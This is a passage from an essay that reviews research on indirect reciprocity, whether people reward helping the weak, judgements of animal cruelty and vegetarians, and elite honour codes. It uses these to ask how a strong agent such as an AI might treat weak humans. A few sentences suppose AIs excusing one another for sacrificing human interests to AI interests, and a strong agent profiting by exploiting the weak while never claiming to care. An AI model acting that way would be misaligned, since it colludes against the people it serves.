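*Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) models observers who group agents by behavior rather than by species or nation, so an agent with a well-regarded strategy tends to receive help whatever its current reputation. If observers can't tell whether an agent is unable or unwilling to help, they might group the weak with defectors.

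Stereotypes become more attractive as finding out about each individual takes more effort. An AI could probably keep records on billions of people with less effort than human observers could, which would weaken its excuse for using a group label. But in the model, stereotyping can persist even after individual information becomes easy enough to get that a population could do without stereotypes. It may therefore be easier for observers to judge humans individually from the start than to switch later.

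## Do people reward those who help others who cannot repay?

In the models, observers reward help to the weak only if their assessment rule requires it. Experiments can show what people do when they are given no rule. The most direct test used a charity, because its beneficiaries would never meet the donors or repay them.

### Giving to UNICEF in front of the group

In *Donors to charity gain in both indirect reciprocity and political reputation*, Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) added donations to UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, to an ordinary game of indirect reciprocity. Seventy-two students in Hamburg played in 12 groups of six. Each group also had a seventh player, a student with secret instructions from the experimenters. The players used the names of moons as pseudonyms and could follow every decision on a large screen.

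Each player started with 35 Deutschmarks (DM), worth about £17. In each of 16 rounds, every player decided separately whether to give DM 2.50 to a particular member of the group and whether to give DM 2.50 to UNICEF. Each gift was worth DM 4 to its recipient. Players could see both kinds of decision the group member had made in earlier rounds, and they knew that nobody they helped could repay them directly.

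In *Human Cooperative Behavior*, the doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, Semmann (2003) calls the recipients of such donations "equivalent to defectors in the game" because they are unlikely to help anyone in the group. The recipients were therefore weak agents from the students' point of view.

Students who gave more to other players received more in return. Those who gave more to UNICEF also received more, even after accounting for their gifts to other players. The cleanest comparison is among the 12 planted players, who all alternated between yes and no when a group member needed money. Six of them always gave to UNICEF and the other six never did. The students refused the UNICEF givers 30% of the time and the non-givers 52% of the time. Over the whole game, the givers received DM 12.80 more.

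However, the givers had spent 16 × 2.50 = DM 40 on UNICEF. Each gift brought back about DM 0.80 and left the giver DM 1.70 worse off. The reputation they earned was worth less than a third of *c*, the cost of helping. A student who cared only about money would have done better to give UNICEF nothing.

Giving to UNICEF may also have won donors votes. After the last round, the experimenters held an unannounced secret ballot in which the students chose a member of their group as a possible delegate to the students' council. Players who had given more to UNICEF got more votes, even after allowing for what they gave to other players. The six planted players who gave to UNICEF received eight votes in total, and the six who didn't received three. If the students had spread their votes evenly, each set would have received about five.

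Semmann suggests that charity improves political reputation more than helping within the group does, but the evidence is thin. Players who gave more to other players also tended to get more votes, though this link was weak and could have been due to chance, and the experiment didn't test whether the two effects differed. The poll was also staged, so students gave up nothing by voting for a generous player.

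The donors cared whether others knew what they gave. Milinski reports that players in other groups, who knew that nobody would learn what they gave to UNICEF, gave "dramatically less".

### Which rule were the students using?

If the students had considered UNICEF's beneficiaries bad for never giving to the group, none of the leading eight rules would have rewarded a donor in good standing for helping them. The students must therefore have either treated the beneficiaries as good by default or considered only whether the donor gave.

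Another experiment in Milinski's review supports the second explanation. Each of 23 groups included a planted player who refused every request. Under a standing rule, students could refuse this player without losing their reputation. But when students did so, other students refused them much more often than a standing rule predicts, and almost as often as image scoring predicts. The students seemed to expect this, because they compensated by refusing other people less often. The group's response was harsher than the neutral ratings people gave justified defection in the previous section's experiments.

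Milinski thinks people use image scoring because it is practical. Judging someone by standing requires a long chain of information about past partners, and one missing piece can make the judgement impossible. Under image scoring, someone with 15 more acts of help than refusals still looks helpful if an observer missed a few of those acts.

Observers who use image scoring would reward help to the weak, but no more than the same help to anyone else.

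Milinski and others later used a similar design in which groups of six students could pay for a newspaper advertisement about protecting the climate. Students paid substantially more when the others could see what they gave, and those who had contributed received more help in the alternating game. Here the students were among the beneficiaries, at least in principle. In a further experiment, players helped people who had been generous in a different group as readily as people who had been generous in their own, so helping outsiders can earn someone help within their own group.

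### Volunteering in front of classmates

In the UNICEF game, strangers judged one another by a short list of yeses and noes. In 2007, Bereczkei, Birkas and Kerekes ran a study in a setting closer to everyday life, with 214 students at the University of Pécs in Hungary. The students came from 18 seminar groups of 8 to 14 people, and group members had typically known each other for only a few months. They first filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, which three classmates they liked or respected most.

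Four to six weeks later, a representative of a real charity visited each seminar and asked for volunteers. The tasks included caring for old or disabled people, providing health care for the homeless and helping mentally handicapped children. Each would take three or four hours. In ten groups, students volunteered by raising their hands and announcing what they would do. In the other eight, they filled in a form that their classmates didn't see.

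| | Volunteered in public | Volunteered in private |
|---|---|---|
| Share of students who volunteered | 50% (61 of 123) | 25% (23 of 91) |
| Change in volunteers' popularity score | +1.84 | +0.35 |
| Change in other students' popularity score | −0.68 | +0.21 |

At the end of the same seminar, the students answered the popularity questions again. Public volunteers had become more popular, while classmates who hadn't volunteered had become slightly less popular. In the private groups, the small difference between volunteers and others could easily have been due to chance. Only about 4% of the students suspected a connection between the charity's visit and the surveys.

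Bereczkei and colleagues ran the second survey on the same day so that other events wouldn't affect the scores. The students were therefore rewarding a promise, since no volunteer had yet taken an old person's blood pressure. The study doesn't show whether the gain lasted until the volunteers did their work or whether it would have survived a broken promise. It also measured whom students said they liked, so they could reward a volunteer without giving anything up, unlike the UNICEF players.

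### A comparison with ordinary help

Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, tested what people get for helping someone who could help others in turn, which gives a baseline for judging these rewards. The experiment took place in an online community whose 5.5 million members provide one another with a free service when they travel. The researchers created profiles of imaginary Dutch and Israeli travellers. Half showed that the traveller had provided the service to others in the past. The rest were similar and also had references calling the traveller a good person, but showed no history of providing the service.

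They sent 189 requests. Members accepted 28.1% of those from travellers with a record of helping and 12.9% of those from travellers without one. Members also replied more often to the first group. The pattern held for Dutch men, Dutch women and Israeli men, but not for Israeli women, who got slightly more acceptances without a record. With only 19 requests for each type of Israeli profile, that exception may be due to chance.

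A record of helping thus roughly doubled the chance of getting help straight away. In the UNICEF game, always giving to charity raised the planted players' chance of getting help from 48% to 70%. The two effects aren't directly comparable, because the decisions and the people were different, but neither suggests that observers ignore help given to people outside the exchange.

Members may also have felt safer dealing with travellers who had looked after strangers without trouble, and van Apeldoorn and Schram accept that trust could explain part of their result. A record of donating to a distant charity would be weaker evidence that someone is safe to deal with.

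They also looked for upstream reciprocity, in which someone who has received help passes it on to a third person. Members who seemed to have received more of the service from others were no more likely to accept a request. *Does Indirect Reciprocity Motivate People to Behave Prosocially Toward Organizations?* (Mandel, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) found something similar to upstream reciprocity in a field experiment with 9,442 people. Those who had benefited from a non-profit's services were more likely to donate when it urged them to "pay it forward" rather than "help someone else".

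Upstream reciprocity does little for someone who helps a weak agent, though, because a weak agent has nothing to pass on, so the helper's reward has to come from people who saw the help.

### What are observers rewarding?

An observer might reward a helper out of concern for the person helped, or because the help suggests how the helper would treat the observer if they met. *How Altruistic Is Indirect Reciprocity?* describes a way to separate these two motives. In its game, an employer pays wages to two workers, and one of them can then reward the employer by working harder. That worker might respond to the other's wage out of concern for the colleague, or because the wage shows what sort of employer this is.

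The difference matters to the weak. An observer who cares about pigeons will be grateful to anyone who nurses one, even if kindness to pigeons doesn't predict kindness to people.

People seem to reward signs of a kind character, even when they haven't seen any kind acts. Von Bieberstein, Essl and Friedrich (2021), in *Empathy*, asked 109 students in Bern to divide 10 Swiss francs between themselves and an anonymous partner. The students also answered questions about their own empathy, such as how often they felt concern for people less fortunate than themselves. When offered a prize for accurately guessing how much others had given, they guessed that more empathetic people had given more. They then divided another 10 francs and sent more to more empathetic partners, although they had nothing to gain because they would never deal with these partners again.

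Their inference may have been too strong. In this group, empathetic students gave slightly more than others, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Von Bieberstein and colleagues cite earlier research that found a correlation of about 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. This sort of inference helps anyone who looks kind. Observers who checked whether empathy predicted generosity might give people much less credit for empathy.

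The size of the sacrifice may matter too. In *The price you pay*, Nelissen (2008) ran two studies in which people paid to punish someone who had treated others unfairly. Only those who had paid the most became preferred partners and received more money in a later game that required trust. This is a problem for a strong agent that can help while giving up almost nothing. In the UNICEF game, a gift brought back DM 0.80. Giving would have been profitable if it had cost the giver DM 0.50 and brought back the same amount, but Nelissen's result suggests that it might then have brought back less.

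Hackel and Zaki's experiments on inequality, described earlier, suggest the opposite, because people gave wealthy givers better reputations for larger gifts even though those gifts were no bigger a sacrifice. The results may differ because Nelissen studied punishment, which people don't always admire. According to Milinski, people gain reputation by rewarding others but not by punishing them, even when the punishment is deserved. Observers may want to see a real sacrifice before believing that someone punished out of principle. Even if they do, they may not demand one before giving credit for feeding the hungry.

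### Does it matter who is above whom?

The charity experiments say little about rank. A separate set of studies looks at how people behave towards those above and below them.

In *The slime effect*, Vonk (1998) reports five experiments on how observers judge people who are pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates. In the first two, participants judged such a person extremely dislikeable and "slimy". The third showed that pleasant behaviour towards a superior makes observers suspect an ulterior motive, and that unpleasant behaviour towards a subordinate confirms the suspicion.

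The other two experiments suggest that people are primed to look for this pattern. Participants overestimated how nice a person was to superiors. They also noticed "licking upward-kicking downward" without prompting, however much time they had to think.

In a follow-up study, *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (Vonk, 1999), 129 people rated 20 kinds of behaviour. They gave less credit for pleasant acts towards superiors than towards subordinates, presumably because the acts might be flattery. They judged moderately unpleasant acts more harshly when the target was a subordinate, but rated extremely unpleasant acts badly whoever the target was.

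Both differences increase the reputational reason to be kind to people of lower rank, because that reason depends on how much better kindness makes a person look than unkindness does. To illustrate the pattern in Vonk's study with invented numbers, suppose that kindness to a superior earns 2 points and unkindness loses 3, while kindness to a subordinate earns 3 and unkindness loses 4. The gap between kindness and unkindness is then 5 points for superiors and 7 for subordinates.

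Inesi, Adams and Gupta (2021), in *When it pays to be kind*, found that the difference extends from people's opinions to the rewards they give. In three experiments, observers were less likely to reward employees who had been generous to a more powerful co-worker than those who had been generous to a less powerful one. Observers gave the rewards from their own money in two of the experiments and said what they intended to do in the third. The third experiment also showed that observers made this distinction because they used the co-worker's power to judge the helper's motive, and the motive to judge the helper's moral character. The researchers registered all three experiments in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a favourable result afterwards.

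This evidence suggests that someone who wants a good reputation should help people of lower rank. But junior colleagues aren't weak in the sense used here, because they do useful work, can tell others how they were treated, and may be in charge in ten years. They have less power than the helper, whereas a pigeon has none and no prospect of gaining any. The studies of rank show that observers discount kindness that looks like an investment. They don't show that kindness to someone with nothing to offer would earn the most credit, though the reasoning about motives points that way.

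### Can people see through it?

If observers trust kindness to the weak because it looks unselfish, selfish people have a reason to imitate it. Inesi and Rios (2023), in *How prosocial actors use power hierarchies to build moral reputation*, found evidence of this in three studies. People were more likely to choose a less powerful person to help when they were thinking about their own reputation. They believed this choice would better signal their moral character.

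Among the Hungarian students, a quarter volunteered when nobody was watching and half volunteered in public. If the two sets of seminar groups were otherwise alike, about half of the public volunteers would not have volunteered in private. Publicity still strongly predicted volunteering after Bereczkei and colleagues controlled for empathy, compassion, sex, willingness to manipulate others and concern for social norms. Classmates rewarded the public volunteers even though they could have worked out that a raised hand was weaker evidence of kindness than volunteering on a private form.

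A selfish motive may not matter much for the recipients, because an old person gets the same visit either way. It matters more if they need help when nobody is watching, as the secret version of the UNICEF game suggests.

Helping for show can also be wasteful. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2010), in *Conspicuous Generosity*, model a society in which some people are generous and everyone wants to appear generous. In their model, giving time or goods is always less efficient than giving money, but people often do it because it is a better signal. A well-paid lawyer might do more for the homeless by working an extra afternoon and donating the fee than by serving soup, but will serve soup if that is the better signal.

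Observers who reward the signal have no particular reason to reward results. The Hungarian students became more popular before they had done any good. In the UNICEF game, every gift did the same amount of good, so we can't tell whether players would have given more credit for a more effective donation. A strong agent hoping to impress such observers might choose a visible gesture over something that helped the weak more.

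In Ellingsen and Johannesson's model, people also care more about appearing generous to people who are generous themselves. Looking generous to strong observers is therefore worth less if those observers aren't generous.

Some observers dislike generosity. In public goods games, where each player decides how much to pay into a common pool, some players will pay to punish people who contributed more than they did. Economists call this antisocial punishment. One likely reason is that a generous person makes everyone else look stingy. The students in Pécs who didn't volunteer became slightly less popular when their classmates did. A strong agent that looked after the weak could annoy its equals in the same way, particularly if they didn't want to be expected to do the same.

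### Would a stronger observer give the same reward?

In the charity experiments, the observers were the helper's peers. Every player in the UNICEF game needed help from the others in each round, and players who helped a generous donor improved their own record. This gave them a selfish reason to reward donors, in addition to any unselfish one. An observer who needed nothing from the group would lack the selfish reason. Some of the students in Bern rewarded kindness without it, but they too were judging other students.

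Peers can also imagine being in need, which could lead them to value a helper's kindness regardless of what they expect the helper to do next. A medical student who admires a classmate for visiting the elderly will probably be old one day, and may already have a grandparent who needs visitors. People who will never need UNICEF's help were still children once. An agent that had never been weak and never expected to be might not value kindness for this reason.

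The studies of rank come closer to the question because they compare helping the powerful with helping the less powerful, but they do not show whether powerful observers would reward the same people. Most adults have had a boss, so they can easily sympathise with the junior colleague. Someone who has spent years in charge may sympathise with the superior instead. Self-interest also affects observers' judgment when they are the ones receiving the attention. People who are flattered tend to respond to it better than bystanders do, so a boss might well prefer the employee whom everyone else finds slimy.

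People may also expect less reciprocity between unequals. Neuroscience News reports on research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people expected equals to take turns doing favours, but expected people of different rank to keep doing what they had done before. Observers with this expectation would notice if a strong agent that had always looked after the weak stopped, but they would probably expect one that had always ignored the weak to continue ignoring them.

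## Does a person's treatment of animals affect their reputation?

Animals are a better test than junior colleagues of how observers judge someone's treatment of the weak, because junior colleagues may be in charge one day. A stray cat can't do an observer a favour, tell anyone what happened to it or take revenge. If people think worse of a man for kicking one, the reason must be their own assessment rule. Farmed animals supply something people value, but a cow can't choose to withhold her milk from a farmer who mistreats her, so he doesn't need to treat her well to get it.

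### Kant's argument

Immanuel Kant thought that people have no duties to animals themselves. In his lectures on ethics, he discussed a man who shoots his dog because it has grown too old to serve him. Kant argued that the man doesn't wrong the dog but damages his own humanity, which he has a duty to show other people. He thought that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards humans too.

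Kant said that a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard in his dealings with people. He also said that we can judge a man's heart by how he treats animals. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, because cruelty to animals could be evidence that a person is hard-hearted without being the cause.

Whether observers have a selfish reason to protect animals depends on which claim is true. If cruelty hardens people, they do, because it makes their neighbours more dangerous. If cruelty only reveals character, they have a selfish reason to avoid a man who kicks cats but not to protect the cats, because he would be just as dangerous if he had never hurt one.

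### The man who beat a cat

Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, tested whether people judge an act separately from the person who does it. They asked 68 undergraduates to compare two men who each learn that his girlfriend was unfaithful. One beats up his girlfriend, and the other beats up his girlfriend's cat.

The students marked their answers on a scale from 1 (definitely the man who beat the woman) to 7 (definitely the man who beat the cat). When asked whose actions were more immoral, their answers averaged 3.04, closer to the man who beat the woman. On a set of questions about bad character, their answers averaged 4.47, closer to the man who beat the cat. These questions included which man was more sadistic, which had normal human feelings and which was likely to help the homeless.

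In a second study, 273 adults each read about only one of the men, so they could not compare the men directly. Each participant rated either the man's act or his character on scales from 0 to 100.

| Average rating (higher is worse) | Man who beat his girlfriend | Man who beat her cat |
|---|---|---|
| His act | 80.0 | 73.0 |
| His character | 51.0 | 61.4 |

Participants thought that beating the cat revealed more about the man, including how he would treat people, than beating the woman did. They didn't think that the cat mattered more than the woman.

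The story may make the effect look larger than it is. The girlfriend had been unfaithful but the cat had done nothing, so beating the cat may have seemed to show a taste for cruelty more than rage. The cat was also hers, so some participants may have seen the beating as an attack on her.

Judgements of character can affect people's hypothetical choices as well as their opinions. In another study by Tannenbaum and colleagues, 81 adults compared two candidates for chief executive. One wanted $2 million a year, and the other wanted $1 million plus a signing bonus worth $40,000. Participants preferred the cheaper candidate if he asked for the bonus in cash, but not if he asked for it as a marble table. They were willing to have the company pay almost $1 million more to avoid someone whose request seemed to reveal poor character.

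People also judge acts and character differently when someone harms animals for a good cause. In *The pipeline project* (Schweinsberg, Madan et al., 2016), 25 research groups repeated a set of unpublished experiments on moral judgement. In one, participants compared a pet groomer with a medical researcher who experiments on animals. They thought the researcher's acts deserved more praise but the researcher was the worse person. The result held up when repeated, which makes it more reliable than most findings in this area.

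### Is kindness to animals worth anything?

The evidence on kindness is weaker. Much of it concerns pet owners, who get company in return for their trouble.

In *Dog ownership increases attractiveness and attenuates perceptions of short-term mating strategy*, women read descriptions of men and rated those who owned a dog as more attractive long-term partners. Kogan and Volsche (2020), in *Not the Cat's Meow?*, showed women photographs of men alone or holding a cat. The women rated men holding cats as more agreeable, but also as more neurotic, less masculine and less dateable.

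A dog may also make the person with it seem more trustworthy. *Psychosocial and Psychophysiological Effects of Human-Animal Interactions* describes a study in which students watched videos of psychotherapists with and without a dog, and were more willing to disclose personal information to those with one. But the dog's presence shows little about how the therapist treats it, and the students may simply have found the room more relaxing.

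There is a general reason to expect cruelty to affect a reputation more than kindness does. *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* (Erlandsson, Wingren and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research showing that observers learn more from bad behaviour than from good. A few bad acts are enough to make someone look like a bad person, whereas looking like a good person takes many good acts.

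In their own studies, which were about helping people, giving about five times as much help hardly improved the helper's image. The helper's motive and personal sacrifice mattered more. Sacrifice also mattered in Nelissen's studies of punishment.

None of these studies examined the choice between helping an animal and doing nothing. Observers could think badly of a man who kicks a pigeon but no worse of people who walk past an injured one, as under the earlier rules that condemn harm but excuse refusal to help.

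### How people regard vegetarians

Vegetarians and vegans are a better test, because many of them give something up for animals that will never know about it. If observers credit any sacrifice for the weak, they should think well of vegetarians and vegans.

Research on attitudes towards vegetarians has produced mixed results, according to the review in *Spontaneous verbal descriptions of vegans, non-vegan vegetarians, and omnivores*. Surveys of American students and of adults in New Zealand found generally positive attitudes. On balance, though, people regard vegetarians less favourably than meat eaters, and vegans less favourably than other vegetarians.

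This doesn't seem to be because observers miss the moral point. *Ideological resistance to veg\*n advocacy* notes that people may appreciate vegetarians and vegans for their morality and commitment, but also see them as moralistic. The stereotype has some truth, since vegetarians may look down on meat eaters more than the reverse. It also helps meat eaters justify their diet. Similarly, people resent a generous colleague who makes them look stingy.

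If observers cared only about how someone was likely to treat people, they would probably rate vegetarians more highly. *An Investigation of Meat Eating in Samples from Australia and Germany* cites research in which vegetarians tended to show more empathy than meat eaters towards both humans and animals.

### Does cruelty to animals predict violence towards people?

Observers are probably right to distrust a man who beats a cat, though the evidence comes mostly from violent homes. *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* cites research in which 53% of abused women reported cruelty to their pets, compared with 13% of women who had not been abused.

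Suppose that a fifth of the women in some group are being abused. Among every 1,000 women, 106 would be abused and report cruelty to a pet (53% of 200), and 104 would report such cruelty without being abused (13% of 800). Hearing a woman report such cruelty should therefore raise an observer's estimate that she is being abused from 20% to about 50%. That is a good reason to ask questions, but an observer who concluded from the report alone that she was being abused would be wrong about half the time.

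Of men arrested for domestic violence, 41% said they had been cruel to animals as adults, compared with 1.5% of the general population. The general population includes women, however, and the 41% is the share of arrested men who reported cruelty to animals, not the share of men cruel to animals who will attack their partners.

Some abusers also hurt or threaten pets to control their partners, as *Integrating animal cruelty exposure into person-centered models of childhood adversity* describes. A man who does this is already abusing a person, so his case is weaker evidence of how someone who throws stones at pigeons would treat people. Jegatheesan, Enders-Slegers and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Link between Animal Cruelty and Family Violence*, call violence towards animals a strong predictor of violence towards people, but warn against assuming that one always accompanies the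 other.

A milder version of the link concerns attitudes. Jaeger's *Prejudice Across Species Lines* examines whether people who are prejudiced against other groups of humans also tend to devalue animals. Faunalytics' *Devaluation Of Animals Is Linked To Devaluation Of Humans*, a research summary for animal advocates, reports that the two are correlated in European surveys from 2008 and 2012, without claiming that either causes the other.

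Kant's claim that cruelty hardens people is harder to test, because callous people may seek out chances to be cruel. Slaughterhouse workers offer a partial test, since most presumably take the job for the wages. Kant himself told his students that English courts kept butchers off juries because they were used to death. *Was Jack the Ripper a Slaughterman?* discusses research by Fitzgerald and others (2009) that linked slaughterhouses to more violent crime in the surrounding area. Many of the victims were people with less power, such as women and children, and the researchers suspected that violence at work was leading to violence outside it. But crime figures for a whole area can't show that slaughterhouse workers committed the crimes, or that killing animals changed them.

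### Why eating meat is different

Someone who tortures a chicken for fun will lose friends over it, but people who eat chickens that lived and died badly, or make money from selling them, usually won't.

One difference is the purpose of the act. *Conceptualising Animal Abuse with an Antisocial Behaviour Framework* distinguishes between acts meant to make an animal suffer and acts that serve another purpose, such as getting food. Most countries treat deliberately making animals suffer as a crime. Kant similarly excused experimenters who cut open live animals for a worthy aim, but not people who were cruel for sport. The medical researcher's case suggests that a good purpose excuses the act more than it excuses the person who does it.

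People also object more to suffering than to death when the victim is an animal. In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025) found that participants considered torturing an animal worse than killing it. For human victims, the difference was much smaller or went the other way. Farmers can therefore defend slaughter if they can present it as quick, but a quick death doesn't excuse poor conditions while the animals are alive.

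Species matters too. According to *Speciesism in everyday language*, people give dogs and cats special protection but typically regard harm to food animals as permissible. *Some animals are more equal than others* adds that concern for a species depends partly on how clever, attractive or dangerous people think it is, and on how useful it is to them.

Visibility probably contributes. Witnesses see a man kick a dog in the street, but diners rarely see the farm or the slaughterhouse. Someone else also does the killing, and Erlandsson and colleagues cite research showing that people criticise indirect harm less than direct harm.

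Harming animals is weaker evidence of callousness when the harm is customary. Suppose that 10% of people are callous, and that all of them eat meat, and so do 95% of other people. Learning that someone eats meat then raises the chance that they are callous from 10% to only 10.5%. If 20% of callous people kick dogs and only 0.2% of other people do, learning that someone kicks dogs raises the chance that they are callous from 10% to 92%.

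Rarity can't explain everything, however. In the cat study, participants thought that beating a cat was less common than beating a girlfriend, but those who saw a bigger difference in rarity didn't judge the cat-beater's character more harshly. Custom also doesn't explain how people treat vegetarians. In the invented example, every vegetarian is kind, so observers should be especially eager to deal with them.

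The observers' own conduct seems a better explanation. Most of them eat meat, so if they condemned meat eaters, they would be condemning themselves and their friends. They can disapprove of a man who beats cats without changing what they eat.

### When mistreating the weak is useful

Reputation protects the weak best when hurting them brings little benefit. Suppose again that a good label is worth 4, and that each observer who condemns an act withholds their share of that. A strong agent then gains by mistreating the weak if

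gain from mistreatment > 4 × (share of observers who condemn it).

Disapproval from 3% of observers is enough to deter someone from kicking a pigeon if the moment's satisfaction is worth 0.1, but more than 75% must disapprove to deter someone from exploiting a weak group for a gain of 3.

The share of strong agents who condemn exploitation is likely to fall as exploitation spreads, because those who take part have a reason to stop condemning it. While everyone disapproves, a lone exploiter gains 3 and loses 4. Once more than a quarter of the strong exploit the weak and excuse one another, the next agent to join gains 3 and loses less than 3. When all of them do it, an agent that stops gives up 3 and earns no standing, and the others may see it as moralistic.

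Being useful therefore has mixed effects for a weak group. In the earlier example of an AI that needed zinc, humans were safer because they produced something it wanted and could stop producing it. Chickens are also useful, but they can't withhold what they produce, and their usefulness gives observers a reason to excuse the farmer.

In another experiment that Schweinsberg and colleagues repeated, participants judged an animal rights activist caught hunting to be more immoral than a big-game hunter. Even participants who saw nothing wrong with hunting thought worse of the activist. So a strong agent that expects to profit from mistreating the weak may do better if it never claims to care about them or promises them anything.

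People may even approve in principle of a strong species that puts itself first. In *Humans first*, many participants judged that members of any species should prioritize their own. AIs that applied this rule to their own kind could excuse another AI for sacrificing human interests to AI interests. Some participants also thought humans were worth more in an absolute sense, but AI observers would have no obvious reason to agree.

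## Did honour codes among elites protect the people below them?

An honour code is a reputation system in which people of a certain rank judge one another's conduct and shun those who break the rules. Honour codes among elites offer a historical test of whether the strong give one another credit for treating the weak well. Members of an elite cared a great deal about their standing with their equals, but they also had a reason to excuse one another's treatment of servants, peasants and slaves, much as meat eaters have a reason to excuse other meat eaters.

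The best-known cases come from Europe, the American South and China. They aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often elites behaved this way. The people at the bottom also weren't entirely weak, because they did useful work and sometimes fought back. This gave elites some reason to treat them well, but their work also made them worth exploiting.

### What did gentlemen judge?

Most honour codes are unwritten. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, they exist only in the public opinion of the groups that recognise them, and people follow them for their reputation, not because a court forces them to.

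*Paley's Moral Philosophy* (1859) reprints a 1785 textbook by the clergyman William Paley, with notes by Richard Whately, the archbishop of Dublin. Paley describes the law of honour as a set of rules that "people of fashion" made only to ease their dealings with one another. It therefore covered only duties between equals. A gentleman could be cruel to his servants, harsh to his tenants and years behind with his bills without breaching it. Paley argues that this was because these vices made him no less agreeable as a companion and no worse to deal with in business between gentlemen.

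Whately notes that any class of people can have an honour code, which its members must follow to keep their place. Conduct that ruins someone in one class may not be an offence in another.

Chloe thought that someone who nursed pigeons would probably also help with a wardrobe. Paley's gentlemen didn't reason this way, and they may have been right not to. If nearly every gentleman paid his tailor late, late payment was weak evidence of how any one of them would treat a friend, just as eating meat is weak evidence of callousness.

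In the terms of the earlier models, a member's treatment of outsiders does not change his label. With the usual values, good standing is worth 4 and helping takes 1 from the helper, so he gains 3 by helping an equal and loses 1 by helping an outsider. If the code became so strict that good standing was worth 40, he would gain 39 by helping an equal but still lose 1 by helping an outsider. Members can therefore cooperate almost perfectly with one another while having no reputational reason to treat outsiders well, and they do slightly better by not helping them.

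Dymond, in *The Law of Honour* (1834), thought such codes also did harm by what they left out, because people come to believe that whatever their code doesn't condemn is allowed. His example was a code that disgraces liars but not drunkards, which he thought encouraged drunkenness. If he was right, a code that punishes only the mistreatment of equals could make its members treat the people below them worse than they would without it. His only evidence was an appeal to his readers' experience.

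### Why did gamblers get paid before tradesmen?

Gentlemen called their gambling debts "debts of honour" and paid them at once. Dymond complained that their lawful creditors had to wait meanwhile, and suspected that most gentlemen paid these debts only to keep a good name.

According to Fairfax House, a Georgian house museum in York, tradesmen politely pressed wealthy clients for payment and sometimes called at their homes, yet accounts could still take years to settle. Some tradesmen went bankrupt. Even Thomas Chippendale, perhaps the most eminent cabinet-maker in Georgian England, had persistent trouble with unpaid accounts.

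*Debts of Honour*, a newspaper item from 1891, tells a story about the politician Charles James Fox. A tradesman who had long been asking Fox to pay a note for 300 guineas found him counting gold and demanded his money. Fox refused because he owed the gold to Sheridan as a debt of honour, and Sheridan had nothing in writing to prove his claim if Fox met with an accident. The tradesman tore up his own note and said that his was now a debt of honour too. Fox thanked him for his confidence and paid him at once, since the tradesman's debt was older and Sheridan could wait.

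The story appeared in print long after both politicians had died, and somebody may have embellished it, but it illustrates how the system worked. Other gentlemen judged whether a man kept his word when nothing else bound him, and they didn't think less of him for neglecting a tradesman. The tradesman could sue or refuse to supply more furniture, but he couldn't damage his client's honour.

Fox's creditor got his money by giving up his legal claim and relying on Fox's word, as a gentleman would have done. This was clever, but only someone Fox already owed money could do it.

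The code may also have made tradesmen's position worse, because when a debtor can't pay everybody, pressure to pay his equals first leaves less for everyone else. Fox owed both Sheridan and a tradesman, and had one pile of gold. Without the code, the tradesman, who had the paperwork, might have had as good a chance of being paid as Sheridan, or a better one.

### Whose lives did knights spare?

*Killing or Clemency* (Strickland, 2001) uses two battles to illustrate a change in how warriors treated defeated enemies. In 1066, the English king Harold defeated a Norwegian army at Stamford Bridge so thoroughly that the survivors needed only 24 of the army's 300 ships to get home. In 1119, about 900 knights fought at Brémule in Normandy, and only three of them died, although Strickland notes that these casualties were low even for the period.

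By then, knights in northern France expected to capture one another and demand a ransom, which might be a large sum or a castle. Reputation mattered too. The monk and chronicler Orderic Vitalis wrote that Reginald de Grancy made himself "an object of universal hatred" mainly by killing every member of a garrison that had surrendered. In 1098, King William Rufus released some captured knights on parole. When his advisers warned that the knights might run away, he replied that everyone would despise a knight who broke his word.

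It's hard to tell how much of this mercy was due to reputation. Ransoms were profitable, and in civil wars many knights had relatives on the other side. But Reginald lost the ransoms he could have collected, and his peers also thought worse of him.

Peasants had no such protection. Lords paid for their castles and garrisons partly by robbing peasants and extorting money from them. Strickland links this violence to the same small wars between castles that probably helped spread ransom among knights.

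The siege of Le Mans in 1100 shows how differently elites could treat each other and the people below them. The Norman garrison holding the citadel against Count Helias of Maine had set fire to the city earlier in the war. During the siege, the two sides joked and played tricks on each other, and Helias often visited his enemies alone, wearing a white tunic as a sign of safe passage. When the Normans surrendered, he escorted them out with their horses and weapons, "not as vanquished foes but as faithful friends".

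Norman knights also showed little mercy to the Welsh and Irish, whom they saw as barbarians rather than fellow knights. They sometimes mutilated, killed or enslaved their prisoners. The Welsh and Irish killed captives too, so some of this may have been retaliation. The Welsh and Irish also had fewer castles and less money, which made ransom harder to arrange. Towards the end of the twelfth century, Welsh leaders began to adopt some of the customs of siege in their wars with one another, but both sides in the Anglo-Welsh wars were still mutilating captives in the middle of the thirteenth century.

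High rank didn't always protect a captive. Strickland recounts how a Northumbrian nobleman called Imma, captured in 679, pretended to be a peasant because his captors were more likely to kill a warrior. In the fifteenth-century Wars of the Roses, rivals for the English throne tried to spare common soldiers but executed captured nobles. Even at the height of chivalry, Henry V had French prisoners killed at Agincourt in 1415. The historian Andy King examines how common such massacres were and whether people at the time thought them wrong.

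### Did chivalry include a duty to protect the weak?

Medieval writers told knights to defend widows, orphans and the poor. But in the passage Strickland quotes from Chrétien de Troyes, the French author of romances about King Arthur, a tutor in arms tells a young man to show mercy to other knights who can no longer defend themselves.

Much of the pressure to spare other people came from the Church. Stacey, in *Age of Chivalry*, describes how earlier Church councils decreed that noble wrongdoers should give up their belts of knighthood. The councils were trying to change the assessment rule so that a knight could lose his rank for wrongs that other knights might have overlooked. In the tenth and eleventh centuries, councils also tried to limit violence among Christians, with some success. A council at Beauvais in 1023 drew up an oath for lords and their knights that dealt with the robbery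 and extortion of peasants. The clergy had their own reasons to object, because lords robbed churches too.

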